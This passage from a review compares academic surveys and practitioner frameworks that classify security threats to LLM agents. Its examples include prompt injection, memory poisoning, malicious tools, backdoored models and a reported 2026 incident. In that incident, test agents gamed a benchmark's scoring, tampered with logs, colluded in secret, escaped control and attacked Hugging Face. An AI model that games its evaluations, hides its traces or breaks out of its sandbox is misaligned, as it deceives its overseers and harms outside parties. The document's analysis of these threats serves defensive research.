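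The other two test cases reveal gaps in these family entries. Classifying MINJA requires the human–agent boundary, because its attacker is a user asking questions, but Baek and colleagues list only the environment and tools as boundaries for memory poisoning. They have a separate family for memory that agents share. Chu's table of actors similarly links untrusted users to the tool and coordination layers but not to memory. Kim and colleagues had put MINJA under an internal adversary. Readers of all three surveys could easily overlook an ordinary user as a source of poisoned memory.

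The Postmark impostor belongs to several families. It impersonated a trusted tool, spread through a software update, and was a "rug pull" (a tool that turns malicious after people have come to trust it). Tool poisoning and tool impersonation are labeled as threats to trust but not to confidentiality, although the impostor was meant to copy private emails. Someone who searched the table for threats to confidentiality would therefore miss both families. The scheme allows several labels per entry, so such an entry can be corrected by adding one.

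### Following an attack through the agent's work

A scheme based on the agent's working cycle makes it easier to record the order of steps in an attack. In *Toward Secure LLM Agents*, Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026) model an agent as seven elements: incoming content (I), planning (P), decision (D), tool execution (T), memory (M), output (O) and coordination with people or other agents (C). Planning produces possible steps, decision commits the agent to one of them, and tool execution carries it out. They define an attack as a series of harmful transitions from one element to another.

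| Type of attack | Transitions |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | I → P or I → D |
| Malicious tools and data theft | D → T and T → O |
| Memory poisoning | I → M or T → M, and later M → P |
| Coordination failure | C → P and C → D |

The arrows help show where to put defences because a control usually acts on a transition. For example, a builder can't stop an agent from reading web pages if reading them is its job, but can require a check before a page's content changes the agent's plan.

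MINJA follows the memory path with one extra step. The attacker's question first corrupts the agent's reasoning, and the software then saves that reasoning, so the path is I → P → M and later M → P. In the Postmark case, the decision to send an email was correct, and the harm occurred at T → O, when the tool produced a side effect nobody asked for. EchoLeak begins as an ordinary injection, but the data leave in the answer without a further tool call. The table doesn't include this step from planning or decision straight to output, but Ling and colleagues say their list is incomplete, and their notation can express the step.

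Some transitions are hard to observe. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that planning, decisions and tool use may be tightly interleaved. In an agent like Browser Use, which does several of these jobs in one pass, there may be no point between them where a builder can insert a check.

The survey also doesn't use the arrows to code its 247 papers. Ling and colleagues record which stages each paper concerns, but not the order of the stages. They classify the sources of harmful content more carefully, distinguishing web pages, retrieved documents, tool results, local files and the agent's own memory. A page that an agent opens while browsing counts as web content, while a passage from a document search counts as retrieved content. EchoLeak would fall under retrieved content, a more specific category than "inputs" in Gan and colleagues' grid.

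### One label or several

Assigning each paper to one category makes counting easy, but the rule for doubtful cases can affect the result. When unsure, Chu chose the lower layer and the faster time class. This rule moves doubtful papers away from the high layers and slow classes, the region Chu reports as neglected. It is a poor choice because it favours the expected finding, but it probably didn't create the gap. When Chu recoded the eight most doubtful papers, the count for that region changed by at most two.

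Allowing multiple labels avoids the forced choice, but the labels may distinguish very little. Ling and colleagues assigned the planning label to 227 of their 247 papers and the input label to 225. Their papers have nearly five stage labels each on average, compared with 1.24 cells per paper in Chu's grid. All 82 papers that they connect with user prompts have both the input and planning labels, so for those papers the two labels do not distinguish an attack on planning from one that merely passes through it.

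Entries also become harder to compare. Chu's grid has 28 cells. Baek and colleagues' first three dimensions have 8, 7 and 8 labels, and if an entry can have one or more labels from each, more than eight million entries are possible. Two people coding the same attack would often produce different entries. If they agreed on each of the 23 labels 95% of the time, independently, their complete entries would match only about 31% of the time. A survey with multiple labels should therefore report agreement for each label separately. Chu can't report agreement, and neither can Ling and colleagues, who did not keep their coders' separate annotations.

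Counts can still be useful when papers have multiple labels, as long as readers consider each label separately. In Ling and colleagues' survey, for example, 82 papers deal with memory.

For most purposes, the best scheme would give each attack one label for counting and an ordered path describing how it unfolds. The label could record where harmful content or code first enters the system, since that is usually easier to establish than which part of the agent matters most. EchoLeak would count as retrieved content, MINJA as user input and the Postmark impostor as an installed tool. A builder could use the path to see where else the attack could be stopped. Coding both would take longer than assigning a single category, and two coders might disagree about the path even when they agreed about the entry point.

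## Whether a threat needs an attacker

Classifying a threat by its point of entry makes sense only if somebody put something harmful into the system. That is true of EchoLeak, MINJA and the Postmark impostor, but an agent can also leak a file or break into a computer when nobody has tampered with anything. Some surveys count such failures as security threats and others don't, which is one reason their totals are hard to compare.

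### Five scope rules

Surveys limit what counts as a threat in two separate ways, by requiring an attacker and by requiring that the problem be new to agents or worse in them than in plain chatbots.

| Survey | Failures without an attacker that it includes | Limit on scope |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Misalignment, bias, hallucination, faulty planning | Neither |
| Gan and colleagues | Hallucination, memorisation of training data, bias | Neither |
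| Kim and colleagues | Hallucination and other mistakes, because agents act on them | The risk must be new or much worse in agents |
| Chu | Reward hacking, alignment drift, wrongly learned goals | The risk must come from the design of agents |
| Baek and colleagues | Misalignment, if someone could exploit it | Both, with exceptions |

Misalignment means a system's behaviour differs from what people intended. Reward hacking is a form of misalignment in which an agent gets a high score in a way its developers didn't want.

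Deng and colleagues define agent security as protection from both malicious attacks and "unintended harmful behaviors". They say that faulty plans arise solely from the model's own weaknesses, and that biased or toxic text usually gets into the training data by accident. Their table of papers is not always consistent with this. In the column for the attacker or vulnerable party, seven of the 22 rows for the brain have the entry "LLM deployment", which fits a failure without an attacker. But the entry is "malicious user" for MISGENDERED, which the text cites when discussing bias from training data, and for PDoctor, which it cites when discussing small planning errors that grow, so a count of attacks based on the table would be too high.

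Chu's survey describes each adversary by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. For reward hacking, it lists the position as "None (emergent)" and the knowledge as "N/A". It also lists the position as "None" for what Chu calls the agentic insider threat, an agent that learned a slightly wrong goal in training, passes its tests and misbehaves only after deployment. The survey excludes bias and toxicity in models that aren't agents, as well as people's misuse of AI to write malware or phishing messages.

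Chu attributes deceptive alignment, in which a model appears aligned during testing and behaves differently later, to a supply chain attacker. The evidence is the sleeper agent study by Hubinger and colleagues, who deliberately trained the hidden behaviour into their models. Chu also cites the study as a demonstration of the insider threat, which by definition has no attacker. The study is weak evidence for the insider threat because it shows that safety training can fail to remove planted behaviour but doesn't show that such behaviour appears without being planted.

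Baek and colleagues exclude general alignment failures but include misalignment that someone induced, planted or could exploit. "Could exploit" may cover most of the failures they exclude, since an attacker can make use of almost any predictable fault. They also include unsafe physical actions that robots take because of bad planning, whether or not anyone caused the bad plan.

### The case for requiring an attacker

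The argument for a narrow scope has three premises:

1. Security is about adversaries who want a system to fail.
2. Accidents call for different remedies.
3. A category that takes in every failure guides nobody.

Attackers matter because they look for failures. Suppose an agent mishandles one kind of request in a thousand. Most users will never notice, but an attacker who finds that request can send it every time. Baek and colleagues make a similar point about groups of agents, where a malicious member, unlike an ordinary error, can exploit how the group coordinates. This is a good reason to study attacks separately, but it doesn't show that accidents are outside security, because a company can lose confidential data without anyone trying to steal it.

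The claim about remedies has better support. In Gan and colleagues' table of key papers, five of the six papers on hallucination try to reduce it, and the other is a benchmark. All five papers on bias measure or reduce it. These are ways of improving a model, and they don't have to work against an opponent who adapts to them.

Some remedies for accidents fail when there is an attacker. Deng and colleagues recommend having several agents debate an answer, since their errors are often random and differ from one agent to another. If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, at least two of them will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But an attacker who shows all three the same false document can make them wrong together. Deng and colleagues also suggest reducing hallucination by letting the model look up facts in a document store, but an attacker can poison the store.

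Deng and colleagues' own survey shows how broad the category of security threats can become without limits. Its examples of threats from hallucination include a game character that sends players on a quest that doesn't exist. It also lists users' emotional attachment to agents as a threat in simulated worlds. Both may be real problems, but a security team can do little about either.

However, the third premise only shows that a taxonomy needs some limit on what it includes, and that limit doesn't have to be the presence of an attacker. Kim and colleagues include a risk if agency makes it worse. Their rule would cover a false date that leads an agent to cancel the wrong booking, but not one that merely appears in a chatbot's answer.

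### The case for including accidents

The same harm can happen with or without an attacker. In an example that Deng and colleagues take from ToolEmu, a user asks an agent to share confidential engineering notes with a coworker but forgets to give the email address. The agent makes up an address from the coworker's name and shares the notes with it. If the address belongs to a stranger, the company's internal documents have leaked, as they would in an attack like EchoLeak.

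The same control can work with or without an attacker. Chu suggests a rule that an agent must never send email to an address outside the user's contacts. The rule is meant as a defence against attacks through tools, but it would also have stopped the agent from emailing the notes to an invented address.

Kim and colleagues' table of defences lists checks on the agent's output as protection against both injected instructions and the model's own mistakes. This is plausible, because such checks can work regardless of why the agent chose an action. The table also lists model hardening as protection against both, which is less convincing. Several of the hardening methods it lists train a model to separate instructions from data or to prefer trusted instructions, and this wouldn't obviously stop the model from inventing an email address.

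Another practical reason to include accidents is that investigators may not know the cause of a problem at first. According to Chu, alignment drift can come from unrepresentative experience or from surroundings that someone has deliberately biased. Chu cites simulations by Lam and colleagues in which behaviour changed significantly after about 1,000 interactions, and treats the figure as a rough estimate. A monitor could detect the same change in behaviour whether the cause was accidental or deliberate. A team that recorded only attacks would have to find the cause before deciding whether to record the problem.

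### A package that doesn't exist

The strongest argument for including accidents is that an attacker can exploit an agent's mistake. In Kim and colleagues' package hallucination case, the attacker registers a package name that models often invent. Until someone registers the name, the installation normally fails and the agent tries something else. Afterwards, the next agent that makes the mistake will install the attacker's code.

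Registering the name changes the consequences of the mistake, and with them the value of some controls.

| Control | Before anyone registers the name | After an attacker registers it |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the package exists | Works | Fails |
| Train the model to invent fewer names | Helps | Helps |
| Allow only approved packages | Works | Works, unless someone approves the malicious one |
| Run new code in a sandbox | Rarely needed | Limits the damage |

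The first row supports the claim that accidents and attacks need different remedies. A developer who thought of invented package names only as mistakes might well choose to check that the package exists, but that is the one control in the table that an attacker can defeat just by registering the name. The other rows, however, show why a security team should care about the mistake before anyone exploits it. If the team waited for an attacker, it would record the problem only after somebody had published a malicious package.

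Kim and colleagues list the case twice, as malicious data from an external adversary and as a risk from hallucination. This is reasonable, since the first entry describes the attacker and the second describes the weakness. Gan and colleagues' grid has no place for the attacker. It classes the case as a model flaw because the user's request was harmless and the model's output was wrong. In Chu's scheme, the case would probably belong to the ecosystem layer, where Chu discusses typosquatting, the practice of registering misspelt versions of well-known package names.

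A sensible rule would be to include an error if an outsider could predict it and gain from it. The invented email address would qualify, because a stranger might be able to register it in advance, but the imaginary quest would not. Most cases of bias would also be left out; they are no less serious, but they belong on a different list. The rule resembles the "could exploit" condition that Baek and colleagues apply to misalignment, but it is narrower because coders must identify who would gain and how. They might still disagree about which errors are predictable.

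### The July 2026 incident

This rule is not enough when the agents themselves carry out the attack. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report on the incident, in which several models escaped the company's control.

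The other main account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. No outsider had told them to attack it.

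The conclusion about motive is less certain than the facts about what the agents did. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Chu also cites research by Turpin and colleagues showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so an agent's messages may not fully explain its actions.

The incident is hard to classify if a security threat must have an adversary. The agents looked for ways around the controls, worked together and kept trying, which is what makes an adversary more dangerous than an accident. If an agent can count as the attacker, even a survey that requires one could include the incident. But Kim and colleagues' three adversaries are all people or outside parties with some access to the agent, and none is the agent itself. Hugging Face, however, faced an ordinary outside attacker, so whether the incident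 had an attacker depends on whose system is being considered.

It also shows that accidents and attacks share some remedies but not others. Better isolation would have helped whether the agents were acting on their own or following a stranger's instructions. A filter for malicious instructions would not have helped, because there were none to find. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI would have to understand why the agents behaved this way. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether the model learned the behaviour in particular runs of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful results, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. Neither question would help much in the Postmark case, where the model did nothing wrong.

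### Where the incident would go

All five surveys have a category that covers part of the incident, but none covers all of it.

| Survey | Closest category | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Misalignment; secret collusion between agents | The category for test environments is mainly about untrusted model suppliers |
| Gan and colleagues | Model flaw, with an effect on security | The only flaws listed are hallucination, memorisation and bias |
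| Kim and colleagues | Unauthorised actions | All six attack vectors assume an adversary |
| Chu | Reward hacking | The time class is gradual drift, but the cheating began within hours |
| Baek and colleagues | Reward hacking, collusion and sandbox escape | The entry for reward hacking covers only single agents |

Kim and colleagues' list of risks includes unauthorised actions, and an agent's break-in at another company is clearly one. But their scheme doesn't cover the cause if the agent acted without an attacker, because every route to the risk that it lists starts with somebody else's harmful input, code or access.

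Chu's insider threat category covers agents that do harm without an outside attacker. It doesn't fit this incident, because Chu defines an insider threat as an agent that behaves correctly under evaluation, and these agents misbehaved during one. Chu's conclusion that no test before deployment can detect an insider threat follows from that definition. Tests can still reveal misaligned behaviour, as the July test did. Chu's governance layer fits one part of the incident well, because the agents' attempt to tamper with logs shows how that layer's reliance on logs can be misplaced.

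Baek and colleagues allow several labels, which works better here because reward hacking, collusion and sandbox escape can all apply at once. Their scope rule is harder to apply, because it might exclude the incident as misalignment but include it as an unauthorised action. They define goal integrity as pursuing an authorised goal "without adversarial redirection", and nobody had redirected these agents. Their definition of authorisation integrity requires only that actions stay within the authority the agent has received, so the incident clearly violates it.

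OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of software security risks, answers the question more directly. Its list for agentic applications includes a category called Rogue Agents, for agents that depart from their intended function or authorised scope. The category mainly covers what an agent does after it has gone wrong, not how that happened, although its definition refers to malicious or compromised agents, which might seem to require an attacker. OpenAI could have used this label as soon as it knew that its agents were responsible, before anyone had studied why they had acted that way.

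The disadvantage is that an email assistant hijacked by a stranger's message could get the same label as the agents in the July incident. All of these agents need containing, but the assistant then needs protection from untrusted text, while the July agents may need different training. Recording the cause in a separate field would preserve this difference. Investigators could list the cause as an outsider, the agent itself, an honest error or still unknown, and change it later without moving the incident to another category.

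## The papers the surveys rest on

Sorting papers into categories also makes it possible to count how many address each threat. These counts depend on which papers a survey includes and how it categorizes them, so a low count alone doesn't prove that researchers have neglected a threat. Five of the surveys differ widely on both points.

### How five surveys chose their papers

| Survey | Period | Selection | Papers | What the authors coded |
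|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | January 2022 to April 2024 | Leading conferences and highly cited preprints | One main table of papers | Source of risk, attacker, effect |
| Gan and colleagues | No dates in the selection statement | Leading conferences and highly cited preprints | 41 key papers in the main table | Source, threat, agent features, effect |
| Kim and colleagues | 2023 to October 2025 | Keyword search of papers and web documents | 128 | Adversary, attack vector, risk, defence |
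| Chu | January 2021 to April 2026 | Keyword search of four databases, with citation tracing | 116, from 1,634 records | Layer and time class |
| Baek and colleagues | 2022 to 2026 | Keyword search of six databases, with citation tracing | 66 studies, 22 of them with public code or data, and 11 benchmarks | Surface, boundary, property, architecture |

Deng and colleagues name twelve conferences as sources of papers, and Gan and colleagues name nine. Both teams add highly cited preprints without saying how many citations a preprint needed. Neither gives search terms with its selection statement, so another team couldn't repeat the selection. Gan and colleagues describe their sources in two sentences, without giving a selection protocol.

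Both surveys also draw heavily on research into language models alone. Deng and colleagues' table includes MISGENDERED, GPTFuzz and Perez and Ribeiro's experiments on GPT-3, none of which requires an agent. The table also includes one paper from 2020 and one from 2021, both from before the survey's stated period. Of Gan and colleagues' 41 key papers, 16 are tagged only for the language model itself, and four are tagged for tool use. This fits the surveys' scope, since neither requires a problem to be new to agents. But a count taken from either table would reflect research on language models at least as much as research on agents.

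Kim and colleagues searched for four groups of terms: general ones such as "agent security", risks that OWASP had already named, parts of an agent, and ideas from older security work such as isolation and access control. They removed papers on standalone models by hand, and also included industry white papers and public vulnerability records. Of their 128 papers, 51 present attack methods, 60 present defences, and 17 do both or are case studies. They don't say how many papers they rejected. Searching for risks by their OWASP names also favours threats that somebody has already listed.

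Baek and colleagues ran a general search, then additional searches for memory poisoning, MCP, attacks on groups of agents, misalignment and the supply chain. Their methods section lists the rules for selecting studies but not the number of papers rejected or the number of coders.

Of the five surveys, Chu gives the fullest account and also released its classification of every paper, so its mistakes are easier to find than those in surveys that disclose less.

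The surveys are not independent samples of the literature. Chu traced citations from three papers: Deng and colleagues' survey, Greshake and colleagues' work on indirect prompt injection, and ReAct, a method that has agents alternate between reasoning and acting. Baek and colleagues also followed citations from earlier surveys. A topic missing from one survey is therefore more likely to be missing from later ones.

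### From 1,634 records to 144 placements

Chu looked for papers that combined a term for agents, such as "LLM agent", with a term for security, such as "jailbreak". The first search, up to April 2025, found 1,247 records, and the second, covering the following year, found 387. After removing 513 duplicates, Chu rejected 808 papers on their titles and abstracts and another 197 after reading them in full, which left 116 papers.

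Chu then placed each paper in one or more cells of a grid that crosses the seven agent layers with the four time classes, for a total of 144 placements.

| Time class | Foundation (L1) | Cognitive (L2) | Memory (L3) | Tools (L4) | Coordination (L5) | Ecosystem (L6) | Governance (L7) | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 13 | 9 | 8 | 13 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 63 |
| Within a session | 9 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 42 |
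| Across sessions | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Drift or dormant | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| All classes | 32 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 15 | 12 | 11 | 144 |

Chu's main finding is that the six cells where the three highest layers meet the two slow time classes contain only 9 placements, or 6.3% of the total. If Chu's papers had been spread evenly over the grid, these cells would have about 31.

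An even spread is the wrong comparison, however, because the high layers have few papers in every time class and the slow classes have few papers in most layers. The three high layers have 38 placements in all, and the two slow classes have 39. If layer and time class were unrelated, the expected number in the zone would be

38 × 39 / 144 ≈ 10.3

The actual number is 9, and coding errors could account for the difference. Slow attacks make up 24% of the placements in the high layers and 28% in the other four. The grid therefore shows that Chu's collection has relatively few papers on the high layers and relatively few on slow attacks, but it doesn't show any special neglect of slow attacks in the high layers.

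Chu also claims that this zone contains the most severe threats, so that research effort and severity have an "inverse correlation". Calculating a correlation would require a severity score for each of the 28 cells as well as a paper count, but Chu does not score severity. Chu instead supports the claim with three examples: covert collusion between agents, corruption of long-term memory, and misaligned agents.

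Two of these examples fall outside the zone in Chu's own scheme. Corrupted memory belongs to the memory layer, which isn't one of the three high layers, and Chu's table of recommended defences puts covert collusion in the two fast time classes. Chu also writes that the tool layer has the most documented attacks on deployed agents. EchoLeak, which has a high severity rating, would go in that layer. Slow attacks may well be harder to detect, but they don't necessarily do more damage.

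### Papers admitted to fill thin areas

Preprints from before 2025 needed at least 20 citations to enter Chu's collection, while papers from leading conferences needed none. Newer preprints have had little time to collect citations, so Chu relaxed the rule for those in thinly covered areas, which Chu describes as having three papers or fewer per cell. Of the recent papers, 18 had enough citations anyway and 26 entered through this exception.

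Choosing papers because they fill gaps makes the gaps look smaller, which works against the study's main finding. The exception added papers to thin cells, while recent preprints on crowded topics such as jailbreaking still needed 20 citations, so the zone would probably look emptier under a single rule. Chu says that removing the 26 papers would lower the count in any thin cell by at most two, but this leaves the exact figure uncertain, because the zone's total could still fall from 9 to 2.

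The exception is a bigger problem for Chu's claims about trends. The cell for cross-session attacks on memory grew from three papers to six between the two searches, and Chu concludes that such attacks are gaining momentum. MINJA, one of the three additions that Chu names, appeared at a leading conference and would have qualified in any year. The other two, including an attack called MemoryGraft, are preprints that would have needed 20 citations before the rule changed. Some of the growth may therefore come from that change.

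Several of Chu's totals also disagree:

| What Chu counts | One figure | Another figure |
|---|---|---|
| Papers from January 2025 to April 2026 | 44 | 53 (31 for 2025 and 22 for 2026) |
| Papers on defences | 18 | 15 |
| Benchmark papers | 13 in the collection | 10 in the table of benchmarks |
| Papers on governance and alignment | 16, labelled as L7 | 11 placements in L7 |

If the count of 53 recent papers is right, nine of them have no stated reason for inclusion, because the stated reasons cover only 44 (18 plus 26). The benchmark figures may be compatible, since Chu could have deliberately left three papers out of the table.

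The last row matters most for the main finding. Chu describes at least five papers as L7 but doesn't place them in that layer. Chu may have put them in the cognitive layer, which also covers sleeper agents. If all five belonged in the slow cells of L7 instead, the zone would have 14 placements, more than the 10.3 expected.

The grid's rows and columns add up correctly despite these discrepancies. But the discrepancies make a second coder more desirable, because Chu worked alone and nobody knows how much another person's grid would differ.

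### Cells without a defence

Chu also sorts defences into 15 classes and marks the cells each class is said to cover. Seven of the 28 cells have no defence marked. Three of these are in the foundation layer, where only the fastest cell has one. Two are the slow cells of the ecosystem layer, and the other two are the drift-or-dormant cells for tools and for coordination.

Chu says that three of these seven undefended cells contain documented attacks, but the grid has papers in six of them. One of the six is the foundation layer's drift-or-dormant cell, where Chu places NeuroStrike, an attack on the neurons behind a model's safe behaviour. At least four of the undefended cells therefore contain attacks, so Chu's evidence supports a stronger finding than the one stated. Elsewhere Chu lists only four cells as having no defences and doesn't explain the difference.

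It's less clear that these cells have no defences. Chu reports that Zanbaghi and colleagues built a sleeper-agent detector that compares the meaning of a model's answers and identified known examples with 92.5% accuracy. It defends against a dormant attack hidden in a model's weights, but Chu discusses it under the cognitive layer while counting attacks such as NeuroStrike under the foundation layer. An attack and its defence can therefore end up in different layers, which makes the foundation cell look undefended.

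Chu also found few defence papers, 15 or 18, while Kim and colleagues found 60 in a search that ended six months earlier. Chu's security terms include "attack", "jailbreak" and "poisoning" but not "defence", "sandbox" or "access control", whereas Kim and colleagues searched for isolation and access control by name. This may explain some of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, since most papers about defences also mention attacks. Nobody has placed Kim and colleagues' 60 defences in Chu's grid, and some of them might fall in the seven empty cells.

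Chu cautions that the map shows what defences claim to cover, not how well they work, so a cell with a defence may still be unprotected. For example, interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model, are listed as covering all four time classes, though Chu thinks their practical reach is closer to the first. Removing the other three classes from their listing would empty an eighth cell, the one for attacks on an agent's reasoning within a session.

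### Benchmarks for slow attacks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that lets researchers compare results. Chu examined ten and found that none tests attacks that span sessions, develop through drift or lie dormant. Chu concludes that progress against slow attacks is "structurally unmeasurable".

BackdoorLLM, published at a leading conference in 2025, appears to be an exception in Chu's own survey. It tests eight ways of planting a backdoor in a model, under about 200 experimental conditions. Chu calls it a benchmark and counts it in the foundation layer's drift-or-dormant cell, but leaves it out of the table of ten. BackdoorLLM tests models rather than agents, but HarmBench, which is in the table, also tests models without tools. The table should include both or neither, and if it includes both, there is a benchmark for dormant attacks.

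AgentLAB, a 2026 benchmark that Baek and colleagues describe, is the best candidate for covering attacks that span sessions. It has 644 attack cases in 28 environments and covers five families of attack, including memory poisoning. In the memory-poisoning tests, the attacker plants malicious memories that the agent retrieves and acts on in a later scenario. If the later scenario counts as a new session, AgentLAB fills the gap that Chu reported for memory.

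Chu might still consider AgentLAB too easy, because its two phases could be much closer together than the five or more changes of session Chu recommended between the planting and the harm. Baek and colleagues also recommend that researchers report what the agent retains between phases and whether the attack survives the end of a task or session. AgentLAB also doesn't settle the question for agents with backdoors in their weights.

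Researchers can measure memory attacks and defences even without a shared benchmark, so "unmeasurable" is too strong. Dong and colleagues measured how often MINJA's planted records misled later users. Chu also cites a result for A-MemGuard, a defence that checks new memories against several sources before saving them. It stopped more than 95% of attacks but reduced the system's throughput by about 15%. Researchers lack a way to compare such results because each team chooses its own agent, memory and attack.

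Chu's ten benchmarks are also only some of those available. Baek and colleagues examined 11, and the two lists have just four in common: InjecAgent, AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench and AgentHarm. Biologists use the overlap between two samples to estimate the size of an animal population, and the same formula gives a rough total here:

10 × 11 / 4 ≈ 28

This estimate assumes that every benchmark is equally likely to appear on either list. Well-known benchmarks are probably more likely to appear on both, which would make the estimate too low. The two surveys also define "benchmark" differently, since Baek and colleagues include AgentPoison, which Chu treats as an attack. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that a list of ten could easily miss more than half the benchmarks, so finding none in such a list is weak evidence that none exists.

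### What an empty cell can mean

A cell can be empty for several reasons other than a lack of research on its topic, and the high layers of Chu's grid have examples of most of them.

Chu's search may have missed papers on the supply chain, accountability, collusion or MCP because its security terms don't include those subjects. The only attacks they include are prompt injection, jailbreaks and poisoning, which lead directly to papers on models, memory and tools. The search could find a paper on one of the missing subjects only if the paper used a more general word, such as "security" or "trust". Chu acknowledges a similar problem with papers that study agents without calling them agents.

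Chu's rules may have excluded work on governance, because they rejected position papers without a technical contribution, and such work often takes that form. The leading conferences Chu lists are for computer science, with none for law or public policy. Chu also notes that the method leaves out most security conference talks, vendors' advisories and reports by teams that test systems. This omission matters for the ecosystem layer too, because a security company, not an academic team, discovered the Postmark impostor.

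The only cell in the grid with no papers is the ecosystem layer's drift-or-dormant cell. Yet Chu's chapter on the ecosystem cites several works on backdoored models that spread through public model collections, and Chu's definition of a dormant attack explicitly includes one hidden in a supply chain component. Papers on such models could therefore have gone in this cell, but the rules allowed more than one placement. Chu seems to have counted these works in other layers or treated them as background.

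Chu's definitions may keep a cell empty. The cross-session class requires a write to memory, so attacks like the Postmark impostor go in the within-session class. Of the 12 ecosystem placements, 11 are in the two fast classes, although Chu describes supply chain attacks as persistent because the compromised part stays in the deployed system.

Some of those 11 placements belong in the fast classes, since a poisoned tool description can take effect as soon as the agent reads it. But if Chu had counted installed code as cross-session, the zone could have had 9 to 20 placements, or up to 14% of the total. Chu reports that the share stays below 9% when the coding changes. This larger uncertainty comes from the definition of the time class, so rechecking individual papers wouldn't reveal it.

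A cell may also be empty by chance. Based on its row and column totals, we would expect the ecosystem layer's drift-or-dormant cell to have 12 × 18 / 144 = 1.5 placements, and random variation alone would leave it empty about 22% of the time.

The most direct check is to search for papers that belong in the empty cell, using specialists' terms for the subject. Baek and colleagues did something like this with their extra searches for MCP, memory poisoning and the supply chain. If a targeted search still found nothing, and a second coder agreed about where the nearest papers belonged, the claim of neglect would be much stronger. Even then, the paper count wouldn't show that the topic deserved more research, since there can be few papers on a threat because it is unlikely or because ordinary software security already deals with it.

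### What researchers have tested on agents

Baek and colleagues separate the threats described in the 66 studies they reviewed from the attacks that researchers have tried on a working agent, because a paper can describe a threat without testing it. For the attacks, they selected 22 studies that carry out at least one attack, describe it in enough detail, and provide public code, prompts, data or test scripts.

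The tests mostly cover prompt injection, jailbreaks, memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Sixteen of the studies test single agents and six test groups of agents. There is less evidence on human oversight, governance and attacks that span sessions.

This broadly resembles Chu's result, but the two surveys draw on much of the same literature. Baek and colleagues' benchmarks add little confirmation. Ten of the 11 benchmarks target single agents, but ten of the 11 also come from the same 22 studies, so the two counts largely overlap.

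Baek and colleagues warn that their results describe only the studies they selected and don't show what the whole field has neglected. The requirement for public material may have skewed that selection. A test of a single agent with a fixed set of tools is probably easier to package and release than a test of many agents that interact over weeks, so the requirement probably favours the kind of study that dominates the selection. Companies that test their own products may also publish results without releasing the attacks.

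Only seven of the 22 studies evaluate a defence. The share is close to a third both for studies of single agents (five of 16) and for studies of groups (two of six). Some of the other 15 studies set out to demonstrate a new attack, for which testing defences is useful but not essential. The count doesn't distinguish defences tested against one fixed attack from those tested against an attacker who adapted to the defence. Baek and colleagues treat the seven as evidence that experiments took place, not that the defences work.

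A count of studies also hides differences in what they measured. Baek and colleagues distinguish three levels of attack success. An attack may change the model's response; it may change the agent's goal, plan or choice of action; or it may cause a harmful change in the outside system that an observer can verify. Researchers use "attack success rate" for all three. A study that counts how often a model agrees to delete a file could therefore report the same percentage as one that counts how often the file is deleted.

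Two of the studies on groups of agents show why a simple total can mislead. Both compare ways of connecting the agents, including a chain, in which each agent passes messages to the next. In AiTM, an attacker intercepts and alters messages to change the agents' answers, and chains are particularly vulnerable. In MAMA, one agent tries to extract invented personal details from another, and chains are generally among the arrangements that leak least.

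These results are compatible because the attackers had different powers and the researchers measured different kinds of harm. To judge whether a chain of agents was safe, a builder would need to know which attack to expect. In a count of papers, each study adds one to the total for groups of agents.

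## How practitioner categories line up with academic ones

Security organisations and companies have written their own threat lists for people who build and defend agents. These practitioner lists cover many of the same attacks as the surveys, often under the same names, but the boundaries between categories differ.

### Five frameworks

Two of OWASP's many documents about agents are the most useful for comparison with the surveys. The longer one, *Agentic AI* (2025), is a guide for developers, architects, testers and security staff. It describes 17 threats (T1 to T17) and groups them under six questions about the agent: whether it works out its own steps, relies on stored memory, uses tools, depends on authentication, needs people to take part, and works with other agents. This resembles Deng and colleagues' division by part, since most of the questions are about something an agent may or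 may not have.

The questions can mislead a team whose system is only partly an agent. In the EchoLeak case, Copilot followed a simple routine of searching, then answering, so a team might answer no to the first question and rule out goal manipulation, the threat that fits EchoLeak best. The team could still find a related attack under tools, where OWASP discusses hijacked agents again.

The shorter document is the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) describe it as a shared language for builders and defenders. Its entries cover different aspects of an attack. A supply chain weakness is a way in, tool misuse is something the attacker gets the agent to do, and a cascading failure is a way for damage to spread, so one attack can have several labels. OWASP also maintains an older Top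 10 for language-model applications in general, with entries numbered LLM01 to LLM10, and released its latest edition in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026).

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, publishes ATLAS. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), ATLAS grew out of a catalogue that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations produced in 2020. ATLAS groups attack techniques by tactic, which is the attacker's aim at a given stage, such as getting in or taking data out. Baek and colleagues say that ATLAS and OWASP's agentic work support threat modelling and security assessment. ATLAS represents a complete attack as a series of techniques, similar to Ling and colleagues' arrows, except that the series follows the attacker's progress rather than the agent's.

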